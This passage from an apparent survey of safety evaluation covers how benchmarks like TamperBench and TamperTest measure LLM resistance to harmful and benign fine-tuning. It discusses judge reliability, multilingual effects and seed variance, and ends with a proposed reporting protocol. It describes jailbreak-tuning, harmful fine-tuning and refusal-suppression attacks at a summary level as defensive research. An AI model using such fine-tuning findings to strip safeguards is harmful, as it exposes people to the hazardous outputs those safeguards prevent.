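TamperBench's malicious average is the mean of the most harmful results from each attack. Hossain and colleagues treat it as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would need to do. By this measure, the post-trained Qwen3-4B looks safer than its pretrained-only version by 0.08 (0.76 compared with 0.84). The gap is only 0.04 in the worst case (0.85 compared with 0.89), which is the relevant figure for an attacker who already knows which method works best.

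The average also depends on the choice of attacks. Across the 21 models, the strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 and harmful training in French averaged 0.76. Adding more weak attacks would lower the average without making any model safer.

The score also depends on the utility limit. Without a limit, the search can select a badly damaged model, as it did for Qwen3-8B. Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% raised harmfulness scores, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so two teams that set different limits could publish different worst-case scores from identical runs.

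MMLU-Pro scores are a reasonable stand-in for several other abilities. When they fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But MMLU-Pro scores did not track scores on a test of biology research skills, so testers worried about biological misuse would need to measure those skills directly.

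The limit is also relative to each model's ability before the attack. The TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, so an attacked version that scored 16.2% would still qualify. The limit excludes models that lost much of their ability in the attack, but it can include models that had already lost it during hardening.

### The whole course of training

A worst-case score usually describes a model at the end of an attack. As Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, point out, a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. They propose a measure called the tamper resistance integral, or TRI, which covers the whole attack. At step *t*, let *S*(*t*) be the share of hazardous-biology questions that the model gets wrong, and *C*(*t*) its average accuracy on three general tests. For an attack of *T* steps,

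$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\, C(t)\, dt$$

Dahlgren and Muhamed's formula has no 1/*T* factor, but their published values, between 0.145 and 0.358, imply that they applied one. They attack each model for 500 steps and estimate the integral from tests every 100 steps.

The next table shows three invented models. Each TRI assumes that the product *S* × *C* changes in a straight line between tests.

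| Model | Safety *S* | Ability *C* | Final *S* × *C* | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75 at the start, 0.35 from step 100 on | 0.60 throughout | 0.21 | 0.234 |
| Q | 0.75 up to step 400, 0.35 at step 500 | 0.60 throughout | 0.21 | 0.426 |
| R | 0.75 throughout | 0.312 throughout | 0.234 | 0.234 |

P and Q tie on their final state, and the TRI correctly ranks Q above P. But P and R tie on the TRI despite posing very different risks. An attacker can recover P's hazardous knowledge within 100 steps and still have a capable model. The attacker never recovers this knowledge from R, but R does little better than guessing on four-option questions, so it is of little use to anyone.

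If an attack damages a model's general ability, the model's TRI falls, as though it had become less resistant, whereas TamperBench discards the result as a failed attack. The TRI therefore suits a developer who wants a model to remain both safe and useful, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous an attacked model could be.

The TAR model had the lowest TRI of the 11 models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, with an average safety of 0.917 and an average ability of 0.144. That safety score means it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, while guessing would get 25% right and give a safety of 0.75. The model was therefore probably failing to give usable answers, as it often did on MMLU-Pro.

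Small differences in TRI mean little. A version of Llama 3 8B hardened by disturbing its internal activity during training scored 0.321, and the unhardened Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Changing the number of examples per update moved the unhardened model's score by 0.022. Phi-3-Mini, which had no special hardening, scored highest at 0.358. Because *S*(*t*) counts wrong answers from the first step, a model that started with little knowledge of hazardous biology can score well without resisting fine-tuning.

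The stopping point also matters in benign fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on ordinary tasks for five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and less common later. Accuracy on the task was usually highest at the end, so a company would probably keep the final version. After training on school mathematics, the most accurate version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 6.9% of requests, up from 5.1% before training. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. A benign score taken from the most harmful settings, like TamperBench's, would show neither result.

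### The judge and the requests

Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other safety tests on 48 combinations of model and attack. The increases in harmfulness on StrongREJECT had rank correlations of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54 with the increases on the other tests. If the increases roughly follow a bell curve, these correlations imply that StrongREJECT and another test would rank two combinations in opposite orders in 24% to 31% of comparisons.

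Automatic judges agree more about large differences than about small ones. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) used eight of them to score the same answers from two models under two attacks. One attack altered the prompt, and the other suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal. All eight judges scored the second attack as far more effective, but they disagreed about which model was more vulnerable to the first. People rated the altered prompts as succeeding at nearly the same rate on both models, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. One judge gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. This last judge counted 34 of Llama-3's answers as successes when people did not, and 32 of those appeared to be refusals. Neither attack involved fine-tuning, but a judge could make the same mistakes with fine-tuned models.

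The choice of test requests can even reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model safer. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, it became safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

Refusing is also different from giving a harmless answer. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers both by searching for refusal phrases and with a safety classifier. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, and in 92% of these the classifier rated the answer safe even though it contained no refusal phrase. Some of those answers could be harmless replies and others nonsense.

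Studies may disagree about longer benign training because they measure different things. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) counted how often models complied with harmful requests, and found that compliance rose or stayed level over five passes through the training data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mostly used a judge of harmful content, and generally saw harmful answers decline with longer training. When they used both measures on a small Llama model trained on Alpaca, compliance rose overall between the first and fifth passes while harmfulness fell.

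Either kind of judge can score a damaged model wrongly. After Qwen3-4B learned to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, it often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. The judge rated many of these answers unsafe, and the model's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. StrongREJECT scores a useless answer 0, which avoids this error but makes a broken model look safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of a model's answers alongside their safety, because unusually high perplexity can reveal incoherent text.

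### When refusals and content rank methods differently

The ranking of hardening methods can also depend on the measure. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Booster with Vaccine, a method that disturbs a model's internal activity during safety training so that its refusals survive similar disturbances later. The researchers call the combination VaccineBooster. They applied each method to Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the hardened models on 500 harmful examples. The content score comes from OpenAI's moderation tool, and lower is safer.

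| Hardening | Requests refused after attack | Content score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 4 of 10 | 0.329 |
| Vaccine alone | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |

Booster kept the most refusals, while VaccineBooster produced the least harmful content. But the study used only ten requests, and its main comparison used one run per method. The difference between five refusals and two could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35), and there were twice as many refusals in a second run of VaccineBooster with identical settings. Akram and colleagues estimate that reliably distinguishing rates of 50% and 20% would take about 40 requests per method. They describe the trade-off as an observed pattern, not an established effect, and they did not test benign fine-tuning.

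They also calculated a combined "resilience" score, which shows what can go wrong when a single number mixes several measures:

$$\max\Big(0,\ 50 - \frac{H_1}{2}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\ 25 - \frac{H_1 - H_0}{2}\Big) + \frac{R}{4}$$

Here *H*<sub>0</sub> and *H*<sub>1</sub> are harm scores before and after the attack, and *R* is the percentage of requests refused afterward. The first VaccineBooster run had *H*<sub>0</sub> = 24, *H*<sub>1</sub> = 20 and *R* = 20, for a total of 72. The second had *H*<sub>0</sub> = 32, *H*<sub>1</sub> = 20 and *R* = 40, for a total of 81. Four of the second run's nine extra points came from its higher harm score before the attack. Booster's total of 82 is only one point higher than the second run's.

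The harm score was unreliable because it counted words from a list of alarming words. A refusal that called a request "harmful and illegal" could score 30, while a dangerous answer that contained none of the listed words scored 0. Akram and colleagues therefore do not use the resilience score to rank methods.

### Language and chance

Most tests of benign fine-tuning use English data and English requests. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight other languages and trained six small models on each version. The table gives the share of harmful requests that three of the models complied with, averaged over three runs.

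| Model | Training language | English requests, before → after | Requests in the training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
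| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After Hindi training, Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi, so the direction of the effect depended on the test language. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests, but this may reflect damage to the model rather than an improvement, because it also complied with fewer harmless ones.

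English tests could also miss a serious problem in a somewhat larger model, Gemma-3-4B. Training it in other languages generally made it less likely to comply with harmful requests in English, but after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

The score also depends on the strength of the training. With Portuguese data and a gentler setting, compliance with English requests rose by 6.6 points in Gemma-3-1B and 7.6 in Llama-3.2-1B. With the setting used in the table, it rose by 41.8 points in Gemma and 15.0 in Llama. A tester who used only the gentler setting would have judged the two models about equally robust.

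Results vary by chance even with the same data and settings. Fraser and colleagues repeated each benign fine-tuning run five times with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of harmful requests after one run on Dolly and 82% after another. If results follow a bell curve, a range of 9 points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4. With that much variation, two models fine-tuned once each would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Most cases were less noisy, but many published comparisons rely on single runs and much smaller differences.

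The same dataset can also require more change from some models than from others. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in Dolly and Alpaca with Llama-3.2-1B's own answers to the same questions, training did far less damage. A model that already writes much like the fine-tuning data may therefore look robust because it has little to learn.

A tuned model's answers to the same request also vary, because models usually generate text partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each request only once misclassified 7.6% of requests. One answer per request reasonably represents what an ordinary user will see, but a malicious user can repeat a request until the model complies.

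### The smallest report that would answer both questions

A useful report could still be short. It would first give the model's harmfulness score, refusal rate and general ability before fine-tuning, because readers need these to interpret the rest. It would then give two sets of results, using the same judge and the same several hundred requests.

| | Benign fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
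|---|---|---|
| Data | Three common tasks, at least one not in English | Openly harmful examples and the strongest known jailbreak-tuning data |
| Choice of settings | Best performance on the task | Highest harmfulness within a stated utility limit |
| Amount of training | Until the task score stops improving | Results after 16, 128 and 1,024 updates |
| Repeats | Five runs per task | Five more runs of each attack's best setting |
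| Main figures | Average and highest harmfulness for each task | Highest harmfulness at each amount of training |

Both sets would include refusal rates and a check that the answers are coherent, so readers could tell a safe model from a broken one. Testing with requests in the language of the non-English task would catch failures like Gemma-3-4B's. Testers should also count the benign runs toward the overall worst-case score, so that a low score would at least cover those three tasks.

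This would take about 105 fine-tuning runs per model: 15 benign runs, 40 settings for each of two attacks, and ten repeats. Choosing good settings for the ordinary tasks would take additional runs. TamperBench's search uses 320 runs per model. Developers would not have to build the adversarial half from scratch because the code for TamperBench and TamperTest is public, although Casper and colleagues point out that little infrastructure exists for testing how models respond to tampering.

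Suppose a report of this kind gave a model an average harmfulness of 0.04 over the benign runs, with a maximum of 0.09, and worst-case scores of 0.10 after 16 harmful updates, 0.55 after 128 and 0.86 after 1,024. A hotel could reasonably train this model on booking questions, although it should test the result if its data looked very different from the three benign tasks. A developer deciding whether to release the weights should assume that anyone who runs about a thousand harmful updates can remove most of the model's refusals.
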